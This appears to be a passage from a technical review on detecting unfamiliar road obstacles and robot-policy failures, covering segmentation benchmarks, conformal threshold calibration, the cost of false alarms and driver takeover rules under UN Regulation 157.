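Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2024), in *Mask2Anomaly*, argue that judging each pixel separately causes both the uncertainty at object edges and many other false alarms. Their network instead proposes a set of masks. Each mask q gives a value M_q(x) between 0 and 1 for how strongly it covers pixel x, together with a probability C_q(k) that the covered region belongs to class k. The support for class k at that pixel is

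P_k(x) = Σ_q C_q(k) · M_q(x)

and the novelty score is 1 − max P_k(x).

Suppose one mask is 99% certain to be road and covers the asphalt with a strength of 0.98 but the tyre with 0.08. If no other mask covers either place, the score is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.03, on the asphalt and 1 − 0.99 × 0.08, or about 0.92, on the tyre. Support for all the known classes can be low at once because it does not have to add up to 1.

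RbA, short for "rejected by all", also uses masks but adds up the support for all the known classes and flags pixels where the total is low. At the edge of a car, road and car might each have a support of 0.5. The maximum is 0.5, which is low enough to look suspicious, but the total is 1, so RbA treats the pixel as familiar.

In the obstacle-track results listed by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA's average precision rose from 87.9% to 95.1% with outlier exposure, and its false positive rate at 95% recall fell from 3.3% to 0.08%. But RbA's object F1 was only 57.4%, compared with 68.2% for Mask2Anomaly, which had slightly lower average precision.

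A method called LR had the highest object F1 on both the obstacle track (78.4%) and Lost and Found (72.6%). Yet on Lost and Found its false positive rate at 95% recall was 100%, a weakness that object F1 alone does not reveal. LR probably gives parts of some obstacles the lowest possible score, so it can reach 95% recall only by flagging everything.

### What foundation models have added

A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images, often without labels. Its features were learned without the 19 road classes, so they are more likely to retain the differences between a tyre and asphalt.

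PixOOD uses the features of DINOv2, a foundation model from Meta, and needs no outlier objects for training. It divides the image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and stores 1,000 typical feature vectors for each Cityscapes class. For a new patch, it combines the distance to the nearest stored vector of each class with a small classifier's output for that class. It then calculates the share of the class's training patches that looked at least as unusual. A score of 0.99 means that this share is 1% even for the best-matching class.

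*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the robot failure predictor SAFE, uses the newer DINOv3 to estimate how common each location's features are for the known classes. It then averages the scores within each region outlined by SAM3, a model that outlines objects. It also uses SAM3 to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and sets the score there to the lowest value in the image. In the paper's example, this removes a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. The same step could also remove the alarm for a real hazard, such as a flat steel plate that SAM3 includes in the road.

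Models that link images with text can help in a similar way. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that using one raised Mask2Anomaly's average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 46.0% to 69.5%. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) filters candidate regions by their location and how well they match text descriptions, and reports 75.0% on the same benchmark without retraining a network.

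A large model is not sufficient by itself. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025), a training-free method that used one reached 50.0% on RoadAnomaly, while the best trained method reached 95.2%.

The next table shows progress on SegmentMeIfYouCan, with figures in per cent. The first four rows come from Chan and colleagues and the rest from Mu and colleagues.

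| Method | Anomaly track, average precision | Obstacle track, average precision | Obstacle track, false positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 37.2 | 4.7 |
| Entropy with outlier exposure | 85.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 93.3 | 0.20 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 88.9 | 0.30 |
| UNO | 96.3 | 93.2 | 0.20 |
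| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

In this comparison, LARAD leads the anomaly track and MultiShiftSeg leads the obstacle track, although Delić and colleagues claim a new best result there. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, PixOOD leads with 93.6%, while LARAD reaches 77.8%. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects. Leads of a few points mean little, because papers report different scores for the same method. On the obstacle track, Mu and colleagues give RbA 91.8%, while Shoeb and colleagues give it 95.1%.

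The ensemble did worst in this table on the obstacle track. Obstacles make up only about 0.3% of the scored pixels, so a random score would have an average precision of about 0.3%, and the ensemble's 1.1% is barely better. On this track, at least, using a single network instead of an ensemble does not make detection worse.

### From a score map to a braking decision

Engineers need several steps to turn a score map into a braking decision, because a gate that reacted to single pixels would keep the car from ever moving. A frame of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels contains about 2.1 million pixels, so a false positive rate of 1% produces about 21,000 falsely flagged pixels per frame, or 210,000 a second at ten frames a second.

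Checking only the drivable area reduces the number of false alarms. If the road fills 15% of the frame, as in Lost and Found, a 1% false-positive rate leaves about 3,100 wrongly flagged pixels per frame. At LARAD's rate of 0.07%, there would be about 220.

PixOOD's score on Lost and Found depends heavily on whether areas outside the road are counted. De Martino and colleagues report an average precision of 87.5% on the road alone but 0.2% on the full frame, and they attribute the drop to false alarms away from the road. The 0.2% may be too low, because Chan and colleagues describe Lost and Found as having labels only for the obstacles and the road surface, so detecting an unfamiliar object beyond the kerb would count as an error. But on railway images with obstacles added by computer, where the whole frame counts, the best average precision was also only 56.8%.

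The segmentation network that finds the road may label an obstacle as a building and so exclude it from the drivable area. The gate should therefore fill any holes enclosed by road before it ignores pixels outside that area. It should also include a strip beside the planned path, since a deer on the verge may step into the path.

The gate joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards those that are too small. The default minimum on the obstacle track is 50 pixels. The 220 false pixels would be discarded if they were scattered, but they could also form four regions just large enough to remain.

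**Requiring the region to persist** for three frames can filter out random noise. If noise puts a false region in the same place in 5% of frames, and the frames are independent, the probability of it appearing there in three consecutive frames is about 0.01%. Persistence does not help against a stain on the road, which may raise the score in every frame. Waiting for two more frames after the first also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m.

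**Estimate the distance.** On a flat road, a single camera can estimate it from the point where the object touches the ground:

distance = f · H / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, H is the camera's height and d is the number of pixels between the horizon and the contact point. With f = 2,000, H = 1.5 m and d = 50, the object is 60 m away. If the car's nose dips or rises by 0.2°, the horizon shifts by about 7 pixels, and the estimate becomes 53 m or 70 m. A stereo camera or a range sensor measures distance without relying on the horizon.

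The car's response depends on how far away the obstacle is when the gate confirms it. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 15 m/s needs 30 m to stop. If the gate first flags a tyre at 60 m and confirms it at 57 m, the car can slow down gently while a remote assistant looks at the image. If the first flag comes at 33 m, confirmation comes at 30 m, and the car must brake at once with no margin for error. The persistence rule should therefore be shorter for nearby objects.

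### Small and distant objects

An object's width and height in the image are inversely proportional to its distance. With the same camera, a tyre lying flat, 0.6 m across and 0.2 m high, covers about 24 × 8 pixels at 50 m, or 192 pixels. At 105 m, the distance a car at 30 m/s needs to stop, it covers about 43 pixels, so the 50-pixel filter would discard it. A lower limit would keep the tyre but also let through more noise.

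Shrinking the image to save time makes this worse. At 50 m and full resolution, the tyre covers about as many pixels as one PixOOD patch. If the image is 640 pixels wide, the tyre covers about 19 pixels, a tenth of a patch, so the patch's features mostly reflect the asphalt.

De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD fast enough for a car's computer at this lower resolution, raising its speed from 4 to 75 frames a second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. Moving the scoring step from the processor to the graphics chip brought it to 16 frames a second, and compiling the whole system with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running networks faster, brought it to 75. But at 640 pixels, average precision on the railway images was 39.5% for the DINOv2 version and 10.6% for the DINOv3 version, which had reached 56.8% at 1,792 pixels. A frame rate therefore needs to be read together with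 the accuracy at the same resolution. LARAD runs at about 14 frames a second on a powerful desktop card, with images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

### Shadows, manhole covers and lidar

Shadows, manhole covers, fresh tar and painted symbols can look unfamiliar but are safe to drive over. SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track counts flagged pixels on such patches as errors. Chan and colleagues found that the track's variety of road surfaces hurt methods that rely on statistics of the Cityscapes images. Layout-based reasoning also produces false alarms. In LARAD's failure cases, the detector flagged a carriage and distant mountains because nothing similar had appeared in training.

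Lidar can resolve many of these cases because it measures shape. It can distinguish a manhole cover, which lies level with the road, from a tyre that rises 20 cm above it. According to the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), lidar also copes well with changes in lighting. But few laser pulses hit a small object. The test data used in *ReinSeg* (2026), a method that combines lidar with eight cameras, contains 1,960 scans with about 194 million points. Only 87,499 of these points lie on unfamiliar objects, an average of 45 out of about 99,000 per scan. The test covers distances only up to 50 m, the stopping distance at 20 m/s.

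Engineers must decide how the car responds when the camera and lidar disagree. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it will ignore manhole covers, but it may hit a low, dark object that returns few laser pulses. Under a more cautious rule, the car slows when either sensor detects an obstacle and brakes hard when both do, or when lidar alone measures a solid object in the path. The camera score then helps most at long range, where lidar has few points and slowing down does little harm.

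### From recorded images to braking tests

All the accuracy figures in this section come from recorded or artificially altered images and do not show whether a car would have stopped in time. The obstacle track shows each scene at only one distance, so it cannot show when the object would first have been detected. Chan and colleagues warn against treating good scores as a safety guarantee.

Video allows a better test. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, by Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, includes video clips and low-light scenes as well as still images. Engineers could run the complete gate, including the persistence rule, on recordings of a vehicle approaching an obstacle and record the distance at which the gate confirms the object. Subtracting the stopping distance gives the margin in metres.

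A closed-loop test, in which the gate controls the brakes, would also include the computing delay, the car's pitching as it slows and the changing view. SelfOracle's simulator tests, described earlier, counted crashes and departures from the road, but the unusual conditions were mainly weather. A comparable test for road obstacles would place tyres, planks and foam animals on a closed track and measure the car's speed at contact. It would also need long drives on roads with shadows and manhole covers but no obstacles, to count how often the car brakes unnecessarily.

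## Setting the threshold and checking that an alarm is worth acting on

An error rate that looks tiny on a benchmark of single images can make a robot unusable. A gate that makes ten decisions a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of them will raise 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds.

As with ThriftyDAgger's intervention budget, the rate per decision doesn't determine how often the robot stops. The 36 alarms could interrupt the robot 36 times, or all come from four seconds of glare and interrupt it once. Engineers should set the rate per run or per hour, since those units matter to whoever responds. If 5% of 20-minute runs contain one false alarm, the robot stops unnecessarily about once every 6.7 hours.

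### Conformal calibration, step by step

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold so that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run is at most a chosen limit δ. It makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. It only requires the new run to be of the same kind as the calibration runs. The simplest version that Römer and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Let the policy complete M successful runs that played no part in training the score.
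2. Record the highest score in each run. Any threshold below this value would have caused a false alarm in that run.
3. Sort the M values from lowest to highest.
4. Multiply M + 1 by 1 − δ, round up, and use the value at that position as the threshold.

With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, the position is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the fifth-highest value. If the five highest values are 0.90, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61 and 0.58, the threshold is 0.58.

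If all 51 runs are ranked by their highest score, a new successful run of the same kind is equally likely to take any place. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. Because each run contributes a single number, it doesn't matter how long the run is or how closely its frames resemble each other.

A robot that operates all day has no natural breaks between runs, so engineers can cut its logs into one-hour blocks and take the highest score in each. The blocks should come from many different days, because blocks from the same foggy afternoon are too similar to count as separate evidence.

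A small calibration set rules out low limits. With M calibration runs, the lowest possible limit is 1/(M + 1), which is 2% for 50 runs and 9.1% for 10. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 runs. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%, but with the 10 runs they had for each real-robot task, only the 10% limit has a valid threshold. They also trained their novelty detector on the calibration runs, which they acknowledge violates a condition of the proof. As with the autoencoder thresholds described earlier, this may make the threshold too low.

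Seligmann and colleagues had 20 calibration runs for each real task and a limit of 5%. With so few runs, the highest score sets the threshold, and one odd run can raise it so far that the detector misses nearly all failures. In their block task, the feature distance for the smaller model flagged no successful runs but caught only 7% of failures. The same score had an area of 0.83 under the precision–recall curve, so the threshold was the main problem. With 99 runs and the same limit, the fifth-highest score would set the threshold, and one odd run would matter much less.

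The limit also holds only on average across the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, about 43% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and about 11% give one whose rate is above 15%. This is probably much of the reason Podolinsky and colleagues found that, on familiar tasks, thresholds of this type met their false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of cases. Their own method, described earlier, guards against this by requiring 90% confidence.

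### Thresholds that change during the run

A robot arm's novelty score may be about 0.2 while the arm reaches for an object and 0.6 while it grasps the object. A constant threshold has to be above 0.6, so it would miss a suspicious score of 0.5 during the reach. Römer and colleagues therefore also use a *conformal band*, a threshold that varies over time with the score's usual value.

They split the calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ(t) at each step t. For each run in the second group, they find its largest deviation from that average at any step, and they choose a quantile k of these deviations. The threshold is

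γ(t) = μ(t) + k · s(t)

where s(t) can make the band wider at steps where scores vary more. If s(t) is 1 throughout and k is 0.15, the threshold is 0.35 during the reach and 0.75 during the grasp, so the suspicious 0.5 raises an alarm. The limit still applies to the whole run, because each calibration run again contributes only one number. The drawback is that only half the runs determine k.

A simpler rule, which takes a separate quantile at every step, has no such guarantee because each step adds another chance of a false alarm. FIPER's best results, given earlier, used this rule. Switching to the conformal band reduced the share of failures caught from 91% to 72% and the share of successful runs flagged from 35% to 16%. It also delayed the average detection from 30% to 47% of the way through the run. An engineer who cites the guarantee should therefore also report the band's results.

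Seligmann and colleagues used the same threshold at every step because their runs varied too much in length. In a drawer task, the robot may be reaching for the handle at step 100 of one run and already closing the drawer at step 100 of another, so the average score at that step means little.

### Limiting missed failures

Conformal calibration on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures. A random score could meet a 10% limit on false alarms while catching only about 10% of failures. Limiting misses requires examples of failure or danger.

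*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to unsafe situations instead of successful runs. Its warning systems keep the share of unsafe situations that occur without an alert to at most ε, and need as few as 1/ε examples. Suppose an engineer has 19 unsafe situations and sets the threshold at the lowest of their scores. A new unsafe situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and raises no alert is 1/20, or 5%. A limit of 0.1% would need 999 unsafe situations.

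Luo and colleagues combine this calibration with a simulator of the robot and its surroundings, which can produce dangerous situations without hurting anyone. They tested the approach on a driver-warning system and on robotic grasping. The share of missed unsafe situations stayed within the limit, and there were few false alarms, though the method doesn't guarantee that false alarms will be rare. If one unsafe situation in the calibration set looks ordinary, the threshold has to drop to its score, and the system may warn the driver constantly.

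VLA-TuG, described earlier, uses failed runs to limit both kinds of error together.

### Why the limits weaken in unfamiliar conditions

The proofs assume that new runs are of the same kind as the calibration runs, so the guarantee does not cover the unfamiliar runs that a novelty gate is meant to catch. In the FIPER tests, the false-alarm limits averaged 5.5%, but the band flagged 16% of successful runs and the constant threshold flagged 13%. Most of the test runs had altered objects or starting positions, which probably raised these rates. The small calibration sets and their reuse for training may also have contributed.

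A novelty score usually rises in unfamiliar surroundings, so the robot exceeds its limit on false alarms and mostly loses time. Exceeding a limit on missed failures can be more dangerous. If the calibration set contains pedestrians and parked cars but no glass doors, the robot may drive into every glass door without an alarm, and a 5% limit on missed failures does not cover that hazard.

Until engineers have enough runs from the new conditions to recalibrate, they can count false alarms in service. If a gate meant to interrupt at most 5% of successful runs interrupts a quarter of them in its first snowy week, the old threshold no longer applies.

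### How many alarms are real

Even a gate that meets its limits may raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate precision from the failure rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of runs that fail, R is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. Take a gate that catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of successful runs. If half of all runs fail, as in many test sets, 94% of its alarms are real, but that drops to 25% if only 2% of runs fail. The gate and its threshold are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't judge a threshold without knowing how often the policy fails in service.

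### Restarting runs to see whether help would have worked

A correct alarm is useful only if someone or something can still help. Experimenters can test this in a simulator by returning to any moment of a run and trying a different response. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this for two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO tasks and a harder version called LIBERO-Plus.

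They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. Every eight or ten steps, they saved the complete state of the simulation and the policy. They then restarted runs from these saved states 128,340 times, using one of two responses:

- Continue: the policy simply carries on.
- Scripted recovery: the robot freezes, lowers its arm and lets go if it was closing its gripper, then pulls back and pauses. The policy then resumes.

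The script took 20 or 30 steps, and the robot still had to finish within the original limit of 220. Small random errors in the arm's movements made repeated restarts differ. The researchers counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%, which requires at least ten successes in 16 restarts. The last recoverable state in a run is its *recoverability horizon*.

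| Policy and tasks | Failed runs | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable by script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with added noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with more noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, at least one of the two responses could recover 34 of the 66 failures, and neither could recover the other 32. In 52 of the 66, continuing did not meet the criterion at any saved state, probably because the policy could not do those versions of the task rather than because of bad luck. Pausing and then returning control to the same policy would not have helped in those 52 runs, but the script could recover 20 of them.

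For the two weakened policies, running the script was worse than letting the policy continue, possibly because the script used up time and dropped objects that the robot was holding securely. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on the response as well as the state, so an engineer who changes the fallback has to measure recoverability again.

The opportunity to help also ended early. In the first row, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. When the robot later dropped an object, the drop came a median of 34 steps after the horizon for continuing, so a monitor that waits for a visible mistake would usually be too late.

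Each tested monitor raised its alarm after the horizon for continuing in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems. For OpenVLA-OFT, the horizon came so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

An earlier alarm isn't always better. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 failures with 32 restarts per state, the script's chance of success rose and fell during eight of the failed runs. A script that opens the gripper may ruin a lift in progress but work well a second later, once the object is back on the table.

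### The break-even false-alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. This saves time if the run would have failed, but if it would have succeeded, the reset and the extra attempt are wasted. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms there can be before they waste more time than early stopping saves.

They measure every cost in resets. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures the monitor catches, and c the cost of one time step. A failed run normally lasts T_f steps, and the monitor stops it at step t_d on average. The robot needs a reset and a new attempt either way, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining steps:

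saving = c · (T_f − t_d)

A false alarm stops a good run at step t_fa that would have finished at step T_s. It costs one reset plus the expected cost C of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the steps the robot no longer has to take:

loss = 1 + C − c · (T_s − t_fa)

If f is the share of successful runs with a false alarm, the monitor breaks even when total savings equal total losses:

p · d · saving = (1 − p) · f · loss

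Solving for f gives the break-even rate:

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · saving / loss

The table shows the inputs to a monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has barely moved for some time. The researchers used separate runs to set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail, p | 13.72% | 11.43% |
| Failures caught, d | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Length of a failed run, T_f | 220 | 220 |
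| Average step of a correct alarm, t_d | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| Average step of a false alarm, t_fa | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| Normal length of the runs it wrongly stops, T_s | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| Median length of a successful run | 97 | 112 |
| Cost to complete a task without the monitor, C | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, f* | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

The researchers assume that a typical successful run is equivalent to a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, one step is therefore equivalent to 0.1/97, or 0.00103 resets. A correct alarm saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets, and a false alarm wastes 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or 1.24 resets. One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones.

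Out of 1,000 runs, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them, which saves 10.8 resets. That saving offsets fewer than nine false alarms among the 863 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 1.01%. The monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% of the successful runs, or about 63, adding 78 resets. Overall, it adds 67 resets over about 800 completed tasks, or 0.0835 per task.

Better detection alone would not close this gap. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have to keep its false-alarm rate to at most 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5.

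### No monitor beat doing nothing with the stronger policies

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested four kinds of monitor on LIBERO-Plus, where both policies usually succeeded. The four were the progress monitor, a measure of jerky movement, a measure of disagreement among eight sampled actions (π0.5 only), and a predictor modelled on SAFE (OpenVLA-OFT only). None had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening.

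The SAFE-style predictor had the largest loss, about 0.50 resets per task. It ranked failures well, but its threshold transferred badly to new tasks, where the false-alarm rate averaged 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. Disagreement among sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but using it was still estimated to be slightly worse than doing nothing.

Using the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no monitor showed a clear benefit. The researchers also tried choosing each threshold to minimise cost. In five of eight cases, the lowest-cost threshold was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm on the test runs.

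But with the weakened policies, which failed often, the SAFE-style predictor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. Its largest advantage was 0.043 resets per task, in a setting where 34% of runs failed. A monitor may therefore be worth using on a new policy but no longer worth using once the policy improves.

Ordinary accuracy measures did not reveal any of this. The real monitors did better in 61 of 75 comparisons on five measures of detection and timing, but in none of the 15 comparisons of their cost with that of never intervening. These comparisons overlap, so they are not independent tests.

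The experiments have three main limits. They took place entirely in simulation, where failures cause no physical damage. All 262 failures were runs that reached the time limit, so missing one led only to some extra steps and a reset. The researchers also chose the penalties themselves instead of measuring them on working robots.

The third limit affects the conclusion less than it might seem to, because the progress monitor still lost with OpenVLA-OFT when a typical successful run counted as half a reset instead of a tenth. The formula implies that, with the same error rates, the monitor would break even only if a reset counted as less than about four-fifths of a successful run. That might be true for a sorting robot that clears its own tray in seconds, but it would not be for a robot that waits for a person to tidy the table.

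### When a missed failure can injure someone

The second limit matters much more, because an injury can cost far more than a reset. The break-even formula can include this cost. Let H be the average cost of injuries per failure, measured in resets, and let r be the share of correct alarms that come early enough to prevent the injury. A correct alarm now saves r · H in addition to the steps. A false alarm also costs more, because the replacement attempt may itself fail and hurt someone. For OpenVLA-OFT, there are 0.159 failures per completed task, so the formula becomes

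f* = 0.159 · 0.879 · (0.090 + r · H) / (1.24 + 0.159 · H)

Suppose a reset costs $5 and an injury costs $500,000, as much as 100,000 resets. If one failure in 10,000 injures someone, H is 10. The table gives the break-even false-alarm rate for two values of r.

| Chance that a failure injures someone | H | Half of correct alarms prevent the injury | One in 20 prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
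| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 25% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 41% | 4.1% |

If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and half of the injuries are preventable, the same monitor becomes well worth using. In 1,000 runs, its 121 correct alarms save 614 resets and its 63 false alarms cost 177. The net benefit is 437 resets, or about $2,200, compared with a net loss of 67 resets previously.

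If only one alarm in 20 comes early enough to prevent injury, the monitor is not worth using, however severe the injury. It prevents injury in 4.4% of failures but restarts 7.25% of runs that would have succeeded, and the extra attempts cause more injuries than the alarms prevent. In this case, an earlier alarm or a faster fallback would help more than a different threshold.

The calculation assumes that stopping is harmless. This is reasonable for a robot arm at a table but not for a car in traffic, where another driver may hit it from behind. If every stop, justified or not, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an injury, that risk would count as one more reset per stop, and the break-even rate in the example would fall from 25% to 15%.

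The chance of injury is the least certain input, because few developers will see enough failures to measure a risk of 1 in 10,000. An engineer should therefore repeat the calculation for a plausible range of injury rates. In this example, with half of the injuries preventable, the monitor is worth using if H is above about 1.3 resets, or one injury in about 75,000 failures.

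## Handing control to the driver in the car

A gate hands control to the person in the driver's seat by issuing a takeover request. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving itself at 130 km/h while its driver reads an email, and fog closes in. A symbol lights up and a chime sounds. The driver looks up at the road, then puts her hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals. Her hands may reach the wheel well before she works out what prompted the request, where the other vehicles are and whether her lane is clear. She needs to know all this before she can steer and brake steadily.

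### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets international rules for this handover. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself during an automatic stop.

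The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. For a planned event, the car must send the request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, the car must send the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The table gives the time limits and the distance a car covers if it holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration it should normally aim for during the stop.

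| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning, adds sound or vibration, and turns off films, email and the like on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the automatic stop and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Reaches a standstill | 524 m |

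The system must keep driving for the first ten seconds. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for instance because something blocks the lane. It may begin the automatic stop immediately only if the system or the vehicle has a severe failure.

The car should stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder, or in its own lane if it can't change lanes. It normally waits three seconds before it starts to move over, so that a driver who responds late can still take over and other traffic has some warning. After stopping, the car stays there until the driver moves it, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start.

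A driver can end the sequence by switching the system off or by overriding it with her hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that she is attentive. Under the United Nations regulation, she counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or moving her head in a way that fits driving. These checks of her eyes and hands can't establish that she has noticed, for example, a lorry beside her. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on, but the car may not switch automatically to a lesser form of continuous driving assistance.

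### Ten seconds at motorway speed

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36 m per second and 361 m in ten seconds. The regulation requires a forward detection range of only 150 m at that speed. This is about the distance the car needs to stop, since braking at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay takes 148 m. A car that first detects a blocked lane at 150 m will reach the blockage in about four seconds if it doesn't brake.

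The driver therefore can't protect against a sudden obstacle. The United Nations rules instead require the car itself to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve.

A novelty score is unlikely to give ten seconds' notice of a small object. With the camera from the earlier road-obstacle example, a tyre lying flat covers about four pixels at 361 m, ten seconds away. It doesn't reach the 50-pixel minimum used to filter out noise until it is about 98 m away, which leaves less than three seconds. A stalled lorry 2.5 m wide and 2.5 m high would cover about 190 pixels at 361 m, well above the minimum, although a bend or the traffic in front may hide it. SelfOracle's longest warning was six seconds in a simulator, which corresponds to 217 m at this speed.

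Fog, snow and worn-out road markings are better suited to this kind of handover, because conditions often worsen gradually and the score can rise well before the policy fails. But if the score is high because the camera images no longer resemble the training data, the network that must keep driving for the next ten seconds may no longer drive reliably.

The gate should therefore hand control to a fallback controller and, at the same moment, request that the driver take over. The fallback could follow the lane more slowly and use radar or lidar to keep its distance. If it slows the car from 130 to 80 km/h at 2 m/s², the car covers 270 m in the ten seconds, compared with 361 m at a steady 130 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s² then stops it within another 62 m, for a total of 332 m. Without the earlier slowing, the total would be 524 m. The regulation allows the car to reduce its speed during a request.

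### How quickly drivers take over

Studies usually measure *takeover time*, the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action on the wheel or pedals. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies. Average times were shorter in urgent situations, and when the driver was not holding a device or doing a visual task. Drivers took over faster when the request included sound or vibration than when it was purely visual or there was no request, which supports the regulation's requirement for more than a visual signal. They were also faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

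If drivers respond faster when a crash is close, they probably take longer in calmer tests partly because they have no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. A short average response time in an urgent test shows how fast drivers can act under pressure, but it doesn't show that a short warning is enough.

They also found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover times are highly correlated, so whatever delays the average driver probably delays the slowest drivers by more. For example, if takeover times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 s and a standard deviation of 1.5 s, about 0.3% of drivers would need more than 10 s. If using a handheld phone doubled both the mean and the standard deviation, about 9% would, more than thirty times as many.

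Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the meta-analysis used mean takeover times, that some participants may have taken much longer, and that collisions occur among these outliers. They add that it measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds and swerves into the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who checks her mirrors first.

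*Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) fitted regression models to 753 takeovers in driving simulators and checked them against 729 more from five other experiments, mostly by unrelated teams. The models predicted takeover time, crash probability and time to collision (how soon the car would hit something at its current speed) accurately, and braking moderately well. The time available, the density of traffic and the driver's practice with takeovers strongly influenced performance. What the driver had been doing beforehand explained only a small part of the differences. This seems at odds with the meta-analysis, where handheld devices and visual tasks slowed people down, but an effect can be consistent across studies and still explain little of the variation between individual takeovers.

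*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies. Takeover times were 64.7% shorter with alerts and 14.8% shorter with head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road. Takeovers were also 10.8% faster with each step up in traffic volume. A faster response in heavy traffic isn't necessarily safer, because the driver has less room to correct a mistake.

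### Conditional automation on sale and on trial

Two German carmakers sold the best-known Level 3 systems, and both are now scaling back. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system offered in the United States, where it worked only in California and Nevada and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). WardsAuto reported that the revised 2026 S-Class will instead have a supervised Level 2 system. Mercedes-Benz is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

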